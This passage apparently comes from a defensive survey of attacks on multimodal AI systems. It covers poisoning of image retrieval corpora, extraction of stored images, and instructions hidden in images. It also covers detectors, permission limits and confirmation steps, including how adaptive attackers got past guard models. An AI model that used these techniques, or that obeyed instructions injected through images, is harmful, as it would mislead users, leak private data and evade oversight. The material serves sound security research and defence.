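In several other attacks, the attacker supplies the caption as well as the image, which makes it much easier to control the answer. In the simplest and most successful version of Poisoned-MRAG, the attacker copies the user's photo and attaches text that repeats the question and then describes the false answer. Adding five such pairs per question to the same corpus of 481,782 records produced the attacker's answer 98% of the time on average across eight models. The attacker needed no access to the retriever but did need the exact photo and question, which is realistic if the user submits a stock product photo but unlikely if they have just taken the picture.

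A second version starts with a picture that fits its caption, so a moderator sees nothing odd, and perturbs it so that the retriever matches it to the question. This version requires access to the retriever and succeeded 90% of the time. Both rates come from only 50 questions.

In MM-PoisonRAG, the user types a question without a photo. The attacker generates a false caption and a matching picture, such as a celebrity in a white dress instead of a black one, and adds them to the corpus. One such pair per question succeeded up to 46.4% of the time without access to the system and up to 56.8% with access to the retriever's weights. The rate was at most 23% on a second benchmark, where the model received two records instead of one. The genuine record may have helped the model answer correctly, but the difference may also reflect how the two benchmarks score answers.

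Ha and colleagues also built a single attack that targets every question. CLIP puts images and text in separate clusters, so an image whose embedding is moved into the text cluster scores higher than ordinary pictures for almost any question. When the attacker had full access to the retriever, reranker and answering model, one such record reduced accuracy to between 0.0% and 0.6% on the second benchmark.

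Shereen and colleagues tried the same with a single document page. Their page ranked first for 90–98% of test questions when the retriever was CLIP, but never with two newer retrievers built for documents. Pages aimed at one question often ranked first even with the newer retrievers. Perturbed pages failed completely when they were built on a different model from the operator's, so the attack mainly threatens operators whose models an attacker can identify and download.

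PoisonedEye, a 2025 attack, adds image–text pairs to the corpus, and their text contains an instruction to the answering model. The attack can target one question or a whole category. Ju and colleagues and Liang and colleagues both use it for comparison.

| Attack | What the attacker adds | What the attacker must know | Result the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned-MRAG, Liu and colleagues | Five image–text pairs per question | The question and photo; for the less conspicuous version, also the retriever | A chosen answer |
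| MM-PoisonRAG, one question, Ha and colleagues | One image–text pair | The question; access to the retriever helps | A chosen answer |
| MM-PoisonRAG, all questions, Ha and colleagues | Five pairs, or one | The retriever, or for one pair the whole system | Useless answers |
| PoisonedEye | Image–text pairs with an instruction | The question or its category | A chosen output |
| Single document page, Shereen and colleagues | One page image | The retriever and answering model | A chosen answer, or a refusal to every question |
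| FAIRP, Ju and colleagues | Three images per question or category | The question or category, the retriever's image encoder and the captioner | Any wrong answer |
| Vis-Poison, Liang and colleagues | One image per question | The question | A chosen answer |

Vis-Poison succeeds less often than Poisoned-MRAG, but it is probably the greater practical threat to a system that accepts images from the public, because the attacker needs very little to carry it out.

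### When the stored images are the target

An attacker may also want to copy the corpus. In October 2026, *Walking the Embedding Space* described an attack on systems that answer with a picture, such as an assistant that shows a doctor a comparable scan. The attacker uploads an image containing a faint written instruction and types a harmless request. The retriever finds the stored image most similar to the upload, and the instruction makes the model reproduce that stored image.

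The attacker then blends the recovered image with one of their own from the same field and uploads the blend. Its embedding tends to fall between the two originals' embeddings, where the retriever may find a stored image that the attacker hasn't seen. The attacker becomes more likely to reuse a starting picture when its blends lead to new images, and less likely when they return images already seen. In 2,500 queries, this method reached up to 5.6 times as many stored images as unrelated single uploads did.

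The attack reconstructed up to 611 radiology images, 566 document scans and 416 general pictures. These are upper bounds, because the matching test, which looks for shared local features, also matches 5% to 13% of unrelated pairs. A much stricter pixel comparison confirmed at most 264, 318 and 98, respectively. The retriever returned only about 1% of the radiology corpus and up to 10% of the document corpus during a run, and new images became rarer as the run went on. Still, leaking a few hundred patient scans would be a serious breach.

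The researchers built the systems themselves from public data and included no defences, so the rates for a commercial service could be much lower. But a filter on typed text alone would do little, because in shorter runs the attack recovered almost as many images with the instruction inside the picture (585) as with it in the typed request (607).

The most dependable control is to search only the records each user may see, because the model can't copy an image it never receives. This helps less when every user may search the whole corpus. The paper proposes comparing each answer with the retrieved images and blocking near-copies, but the system should return a near-copy to the doctor. Query limits would slow an attacker. The researchers tested none of these controls.

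### Controls before an image enters the corpus

Every poisoning attack above requires the attacker to add a record, so the first control is to limit who can write to the corpus. None of the studies measures the effect of this control, but Ju and colleagues report a result for a partial restriction. Earlier attacks that relied on malicious text succeeded just 2.3% of the time when contributors could add pictures but only the system could write captions. An operator who needs public contributions can therefore accept the pictures and discard the text. Attacks like FAIRP and Vis-Poison would still be possible, as would attacks using pages with writing inside the image.

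As in a shared workspace, each record should also keep a source label, here naming the contributor. An operator who finds one bad image can then remove everything else from the same account, and the retriever can prefer vetted records for sensitive questions. Labels don't detect poisoned records, and their benefit is also unmeasured.

Quarantine gives the operator time for slow checks, but the obvious checks perform poorly:

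- Comparing captions with images failed completely against MM-PoisonRAG. Ha and colleagues set the threshold so that the filter wrongly flagged 5% of harmless records, and it caught none of the poisoned ones.
- Checking captions for hidden instructions and false claims blocked all the PoisonedEye records in Liang and colleagues' sample but only 22.78% of their own.
- A forgery detector blocked 3.89% of the Vis-Poison images.
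- Removing exact duplicates cut the simplest version of Poisoned-MRAG from 98% to 54% on one corpus and from 96% to 78% on another.

Caption checks fail against FAIRP for a different reason. The system's own caption might correctly describe a picture of a bus, so a person comparing the two would find nothing wrong, but the record appears among the results for a question about grapes. As with Shadowcast, a filter that uses the attacker's encoder might detect a mismatch between the picture and its caption, but Ju and colleagues did not test one.

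A better quarantine test would check how each new image ranks for a sample of past questions. A picture of a bus that ranks high for questions about grapes is suspicious, and an image that ranks high for nearly everything is almost certainly an attack. The operator has the question log, which outsiders normally lack. This test should work best against attacks on categories or on all questions, and could miss an image aimed at one rare question. It wouldn't flag Vis-Poison's image of a rooster, because that image should rank high for questions about roosters.

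Preprocessing new images helps only somewhat. Out of 100 successful FAIRP attacks, 93 survived JPEG compression and 95 survived a light blur, but only 74 survived shrinking the image to 90% and enlarging it again. Diffusion purification worked better against the perturbed version of Poisoned-MRAG, cutting the attack's success rate by 66 percentage points. Liu and colleagues purified 335,135 images in 23 hours on four graphics processors, or about one second of processor time per image. But purification also lowered accuracy without any attack from 82% to 70%, which is a large loss given that an attack may never happen.

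### Controls when a question arrives

Limits on contributors work best if they cap how many of the records behind each answer can come from one contributor. A shop may have good reason to upload 5,000 product photos, but it rarely needs to supply all three records behind one answer. In one of Ju and colleagues' tests, at least one poisoned image reached the top three every time, but the attack succeeded 22.8% of the time with one poisoned image and 95.2% with three, probably because genuine records were still retrieved alongside the single image. An attacker with several accounts can get around the limit, and Vis-Poison needs only one image. When that image ranked first, retrieving three images instead of one lowered the attack's success rate only from 70.6% to 63.1%.

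A system can check one retriever against a second, for example by dropping records that only one of them ranks highly. The 3% transfer rate suggests this would stop most FAIRP images, because only one encoder scores them as relevant. It would be much less effective against false pictures that show the right subject. Ha and colleagues' targeted images, built for CLIP, also worked on two other retrievers, and Vis-Poison images ranked first for at least two thirds of questions on all three image retrievers in the 30,000-image corpora. Requiring agreement would also remove some useful records, and no study here measured how many.

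Rewording the question gives limited protection. Ju and colleagues reworded the questions behind successful FAIRP attacks and reused the same poisoned images, and 84.4% of the attacks still worked. Rewording doesn't change the user's photo, which makes up half of the query embedding. Searching with four wordings and merging the rankings worked better, reducing average attack success from 77.6% to 60.1%. Success fell from about 89% to 59% for one retriever, but only from about 76% to 71% for CLIP. Average accuracy on the clean corpus stayed about the same, so the main drawback is three extra searches per question.

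Searching separately by image and by text, then merging the results, gives a worse trade-off between security and accuracy. In a test of 20 questions by Liu and colleagues, this reduced the success rate of their perturbed attack from 95% to 65%, but it also reduced accuracy without an attack from 95% to 60%.

Cross-checking the answer is the last chance to catch a poisoned record. Shereen and colleagues had a second model judge whether the retrieved page was relevant to the question and whether the answer followed from it. Two of their three judges gave poisoned results average scores of at most 0.03 out of 1. When the attacker optimised the page to fool a particular judge, that judge's scores rose to between 0.79 and 1.00, but the other judges' scores hardly changed. The researchers conclude that judges don't make these systems robust. That seems too pessimistic for an operator who uses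 a strong judge and keeps its identity private. However, an attacker could try to optimise against several likely judges at once.

A relevance judge should also work against FAIRP, whose records are unrelated to the question. It would probably approve Vis-Poison's records, because the photo is relevant and the answer matches what it shows. For these, the operator could instead compare the model's answers with and without retrieval. But genuine photographs also change many answers, and in Liang and colleagues' tests they raised accuracy by 34 percentage points, so rejecting every answer that changes would discard much of the benefit of the corpus. When the answers differ, the operator would do better to look for a second record from an unrelated contributor, and to tell the user if there isn't one.

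## Detectors and permission limits that apply to every source

A system can stop an attack from any image source either before the model acts on the content or before an action takes effect. If an email assistant opens the trade-fair flyer, a detector could flag the faint line of text. If the detector misses it, a permission rule could still block the email that would send out the passwords.

### Extracting the text first

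The many existing injection detectors for text can also check images if text-recognition software first extracts the words. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors this way on eight kinds of attack against web agents. The best, PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions, had an average recall (the share of malicious images caught) of 29%. The other four caught between 0% and 7%. Text extraction alone took 79 seconds per image, far too long for a browsing agent.

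The absence of words in some attacks only partly explains the failure. PromptArmor caught none of the pop-ups, which do contain words, perhaps because an invitation to click looks like ordinary web text.

### SnapGuard

Du and colleagues' own detector needs no large model. It measures how sharply brightness changes at each pixel $(i,j)$ of a screenshot $x$, written $\lVert\nabla x_{ij}\rVert$, and computes the variance of those values:

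$$\phi(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla x_{ij}\rVert^2\big] - \big(\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla x_{ij}\rVert\big]\big)^2$$

SnapGuard gives high scores to pages with photographs and small print and low scores to plain pages with a few hard edges. It treats scores below 4,450 as suspicious. Two harmless examples scored about 17,000, while two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672.

SnapGuard also runs text recognition twice. Before the second pass, it turns near-white pixels dark and leaves the others alone, so pale letters on a white background stand out. It then searches the text for patterns such as requests for a password. Darkening the near-white pixels doesn't help with faint letters on a darker background, such as a pavement.

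On average, SnapGuard caught 66% of the malicious images and wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless ones, at 1.81 seconds per image. It wrongly flagged 14% of harmless screenshots. It caught 75% of perturbed shop images when given the image alone, but only 13% in the screenshot version of the attack, probably because a small altered area has little effect on statistics for a whole page.

The brightness measure may also depend on which pages the benchmark used. A perturbation normally adds fine detail, so it's not clear why it would make a page look smoother. An attacker who controls the page could add texture to raise the score. Du and colleagues tested SnapGuard with random noise but not against an adaptive attacker.

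### WARD

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARD*, trained two small guard models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, to read the user's task, the page's text and the screenshot together. Training had three stages:

1. The guards learned from about 177,600 examples, taken from 709 web addresses and ten simulated platforms.
2. They saw 10,500 attacks that also told the guard to report the page as harmless, along with as many harmless pages.
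3. Another model rewrote attacks until they got past the guard, and the guard trained on the ones that succeeded.

Without the second stage, the larger guard's recall fell to 17% on one benchmark when the page included an instruction to report no attack. Adding the second stage let the guard catch every such page.

On websites and platforms that were not in the training data, the smaller guard caught 99.6% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 0.9% of harmless samples. During ordinary tasks with three different agents, the two guards flagged 0.20% to 0.35% of steps. They took 2.2 to 2.5 seconds per step on a data-centre graphics card. The agents needed at least 3.6 seconds to choose an action, so a guard running alongside them added no delay.

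An adaptive attacker with ten tries per sample got past WARD's smaller guard on 5.62% of samples and its larger one on 3.12%. Without the third training stage, the rates were 28.75% and 21.88%. This test favours WARD because the attacker used the same method and model as in training. A different attacker succeeded about 3% of the time, but only with text.

WARD's high recall may not carry over to new kinds of attack, because other detectors did much worse outside their own benchmarks. In Cao and colleagues' tests, BrowseSafe, an earlier text-only detector, caught 95% of attacks on a benchmark of hidden page code but 19% on WARD's test set, where some instructions appear only in the screenshot. PromptArmor flagged 88% of pages with malicious pop-ups, but also about 88% of the harmless ones.

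### One page in four views

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the successor to BrowseSafe, is a better test of what a detector has learned. It contains 38,675 pairs of pages, most built from injections that a deployed browser agent met on real websites over about a year, and the rest from the older benchmark. The two pages in a pair are identical except for the injection, so a detector can't do well just by recognising a suspicious topic or layout.

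Each page comes in four views: its HTML code, a simplified text version (Markdown), the accessibility tree that browsers supply to screen readers, and a screenshot. The table compares BrowseSafe-Guard, a pair of small detectors trained on these pages, with the best general model that Chen and colleagues tested on each view. Half of the test pages contained an attack, so recall can be calculated from the published accuracy and false-positive rate.

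| View | BrowseSafe-Guard: recall | BrowseSafe-Guard: false positives | Best general model: recall | Best general model: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 98.0% | 1.35% | 96.5% (GPT-6 Astra) | 14.32% |
| Markdown | 93.8% | 7.40% | 96.7% (GPT-6 Astra) | 15.10% |
| Accessibility tree | 91.9% | 5.77% | 96.1% (GPT-6 Astra) | 13.82% |
| Screenshot | 92.8% | 6.08% | 83.2% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) | 28.08% |

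BrowseSafe-Guard takes about 0.2 seconds or less per page. Its false-positive rate is more than four times as high on screenshots as on HTML. Some general models degrade far more when given only screenshots. GPT-5.4 nano caught about 90% of attacks in the accessibility tree but only 25% in screenshots, though it also raised far fewer false alarms on screenshots. GPT-6 Astra was not in the screenshot test, so the strongest models may do better than the results in the last row.

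The view also affects which attacks a detector misses. In Markdown, recall fell by 14 to 16 percentage points for several subtler attacks, such as text that gives the model a new role, but by only 4 points for text that openly tells it to ignore earlier instructions.

Chen and colleagues count the test pairs by site type and language but don't break down the scores the same way. Of the 9,175 test pairs, 2,903 come from news sites and blogs and only 46 from checkout pages, where a successful attack could cost the user money. English appears in 8,350 of the test injections, Japanese in 17 and Hindi in four. In about a quarter of all pairs, the injection and the page have no language in common, most often because the injection is in English and the page is not. A detector could learn to rely on that mismatch, which an attacker could remove by translating the instruction. The overall scores are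 therefore weak evidence of how well a detector works on checkout pages or against attacks in Hindi.

In a separate test, an attacker had up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks and revised the text after each failure. BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.53% of the original attack pages, but it reduced this attacker's success rate against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite only from 93.55% to 84.18%. After eight attempts, the success rate was 60.35% with the guard and 78.91% without it. The guard also lowered the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 97.85% to 91.21%.

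These results are much worse than WARD's under a similar number of attempts. WARD's training against an adaptive attacker probably helped, but the two tests also used different attackers and definitions of success. Chen and colleagues did not test WARD, so it's unclear how it would do against their attacker.

A separate detection step is still useful, even if it uses the same model as the agent. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, that model had flagged the same page when asked only to look for attacks.

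### Payloads with no text to find

These detectors mostly look for instructions, and every injection in BrowseSafe++ is readable text. Several kinds of image attack contain none.

| Payload | Is there text to find? | What else could limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Visible or faint instruction | Yes, if text recognition can read it | Limits on actions |
| Text that appears after shrinking | Only in the shrunken image | Comparing several sizes, as ScaleGuard does |
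| Perturbation that triggers an action | No | Checking the action against the user's request |
| Perturbation that changes an answer or a search result | No | Purification; a second source |
| False but natural-looking picture | No instruction, though a label may contain a false claim | A second source |
| Poisoned training image with a true caption | No | Comparing examples across the dataset |

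Cao and colleagues acknowledge that WARD may miss perturbations that contain no instruction. They consider such attacks less practical because the attacker needs the target model or a surrogate and must adjust the image for each page. This is a fair description of attacks that force one exact action, but it is less convincing for attacks that change how a model interprets an image, since Jia and colleagues misled Claude Opus 5 in three quarters of cases without access to its weights.

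### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one image in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Among a million images, 100 are malicious and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless images, which is 9,999. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%,$$

or about one in 112. Perfect recall would barely help, because it would add only ten correct alarms. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. Confirming a rate that low would take more than 30,000 harmless test images without a single false alarm. SnapGuard's test had 948.

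An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. If $p$ is the chance that a flagged image is malicious, a system should respond when

$$p \cdot C_{miss} > (1-p)\cdot C_{alarm},$$

where $C_{miss}$ is the cost of letting an attack through and $C_{alarm}$ is the cost of responding to a harmless image. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, it makes sense to respond once $p$ exceeds about 0.1%, and the alarms in the example are well above that. Both costs depend on where the image comes from and what the system can do with it, so thresholds should too:

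- **Uploads to a chatbot without tools.** A missed instruction can do little beyond spoiling an answer, while blocking a harmless photo stops the user's work. The service should block only on strong evidence.
- **Screenshots.** False alarms add up over a task. At BrowseSafe-Guard's 6.08%, an agent that takes ten screenshots would meet at least one in 47% of harmless tasks if the errors were independent. Blocking therefore needs a strict threshold, but a weaker alarm could switch off the agent's sensitive tools.
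- **Retrieval corpora.** Nobody is waiting for the result, so a sensitive threshold is affordable. With 300,000 images and a 1% false-positive rate, a reviewer who spends a minute on each alarm needs about 50 hours.
- **Training data.** Developers can discard 1% of a large crawl at little cost and without human review. However, an instruction detector will miss most of the poisons described earlier.

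Changing the threshold also changes recall. With a stricter setting, BrowseSafe-Guard's false-positive rate on Markdown fell from 7.40% to 0.88%, but its recall fell from about 94% to 84%. Anthropic made the opposite choice for the classifiers that block misuse of Claude Fable 5. They have a wider safety margin than those for earlier models, so they block more harmless requests.

### Labels that follow the content

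Permission limits can work without detecting the attack. One method is to label each piece of content with its source and give anything the model produces the lowest trust level among its inputs:

$$L(y) = \min_i L(x_i)$$

Suppose the user's request has trust level 2, a company price list has level 1 and a photo from the web has level 0. An email that the model drafts from all three gets the lowest of the three levels, 0, and the system won't send it without approval. The rule doesn't depend on what the pixels contain, so it covers perturbations as well as written text. Security engineers call this approach information-flow control.

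The drawback is that one untrusted image lowers the trust level of everything that follows. A screenshot has to take the trust label of the least trusted advert on the page. An agent that browses the open web would soon need approval to act on anything.

A developer can reduce this problem by using two models. The first has no tools. It reads the picture and gives the second model, which has tools, only a value in a fixed format, such as a date. A date field can't hold a command, although the date can still be false. This works for reading receipts but not for an agent that navigates by screenshot, because each click depends on what the whole picture shows.

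### Removing tools and restricting actions

A simpler rule is to remove sensitive tools while an untrusted image is in the context. An assistant summarising an inbox can't forward passwords if it has no tool for sending mail. But if the user then asks it to reply to the flyer's organiser, it needs a new session with the sending tool and without the image. The new session should leave out anything the model wrote after the flyer entered the context, since that text can restate an instruction from the image.

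*The Cognitive Firewall* (Lan and Kaul, 2026) describes a less restrictive rule for browser agents. Ordinary software checks each planned request before the browser sends it. The destination must be on a list of trusted sites, and the type of request must fit the user's goal. For example, if the user asked only for a summary, the software blocks requests that post or delete anything.

The two checks stop different attacks. In the Comet attack, the assistant opened the attacker's web address with the user's email address attached. The check on the type of request might allow this, because opening a page normally counts as reading, but the attacker's site wouldn't be on the list. Following the flyer's instruction would send mail through the user's own provider, which probably would be on the list, but sending mail doesn't fit a request to summarise.

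The checks can't stop an attack that uses a permitted site for a permitted kind of action, such as buying the wrong product during a shopping task. They are also harder to apply to an agent that clicks on a screenshot, because the software must work out what a button does before the click takes effect. Lan and Kaul's full system let through fewer than 1% of 1,000 attacks, but that system also includes two detectors that work on page code and text, so the figure doesn't show how well the system handles image attacks.

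### Asking the user

Confirmation lets the user stop an action that a fixed rule can't judge. The calendar theft through Gemini CLI succeeded partly because there was no confirmation step. Confirmation has to come before the action, because a finished task can look normal even when an attack has succeeded. Chen and colleagues' guarded agent also completed the user's task in 182 of 194 successful attacks that changed something in an application.

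People get used to approving requests. If an agent asks for approval 30 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious, the first malicious request will appear after about eleven months, on average. By then, many users will probably click without reading. None of these tests measured how many would notice the malicious request.

Systems should therefore ask for confirmation only before actions that are hard to undo, such as sending data to a new recipient, spending money or deleting files. Ordinary software should fill in the recipient and amount in the confirmation request from the tool call, because a hijacked model can write a description that makes the action sound harmless.

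### What Anthropic's safeguards stopped

Anthropic's auto mode uses a second classifier to make many of these decisions instead of asking the user. The classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous, and input probes check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In September 2026, Anthropic described auto mode as the default in its coding agent, Claude Code.

With auto mode on, no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's 129 browser environments. Only about 48 attempts had succeeded against it without the safeguards, so results for other models are better evidence of the safeguards' effect. With auto mode, the number of successful attempts fell from about 380 to zero against Mythos 5 and from about 400 to one against Opus 4.8.

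Probes alone were much less effective in computer use. They lowered the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 0.54% to 0.25%, or from about 15 to 7 out of 2,800 attempts. All seven successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, where 3.5% of the 200 attempts succeeded. With thinking off, the success rate was about the same with probes (0.43%) as without them.

Across the four models tested with thinking on, probes stopped 28% to 54% of otherwise successful attempts in computer use. In coding, they stopped about 70% for three of the models but only 9% for Mythos 5. The probes may find instructions on a screen harder to detect than instructions in text, although the two tests used different attacks. Progress has still been large since early 2026, when VentureBeat reported that an attacker with 200 attempts had a 57.1% chance of breaching Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, even with safeguards.

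The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* points out that the result of zero successful attacks in 129 environments holds only with auto mode on. Even then, the headline is too optimistic, because the result is compatible with attacks succeeding in about 2% of similar environments.

Anthropic also chose the environments and the attacks. In September, it explained that its browser test reused attacks from tests on the older Opus 4.7 against newer models. If that was also true in July, the attackers had no chance to adapt to Opus 5 or to auto mode. BrowseSafe-Guard also did well against fixed attacks but failed against most adapted ones. Auto mode has an extra layer and may hold up much better, but a test with attackers who can see what it blocks would be far stronger evidence. Anthropic published no false-positive rate with these results, so they don't show how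 often auto mode interrupts harmless work.

An action classifier also can't stop a false answer, because answering involves no dangerous tool call. A photograph of a medicine box with an edited dose would therefore get past the classifier, and probably the probes too.

Chen and colleagues' text attacks suggest that false answers are also easier to cause than changes in an application. Without a guard, adapted attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 40.57% of the time when the goal was to change the answer and 7.90% when the goal was to change something in an application. With BrowseSafe-Guard protecting Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rates were 91.29% and 66.67%.
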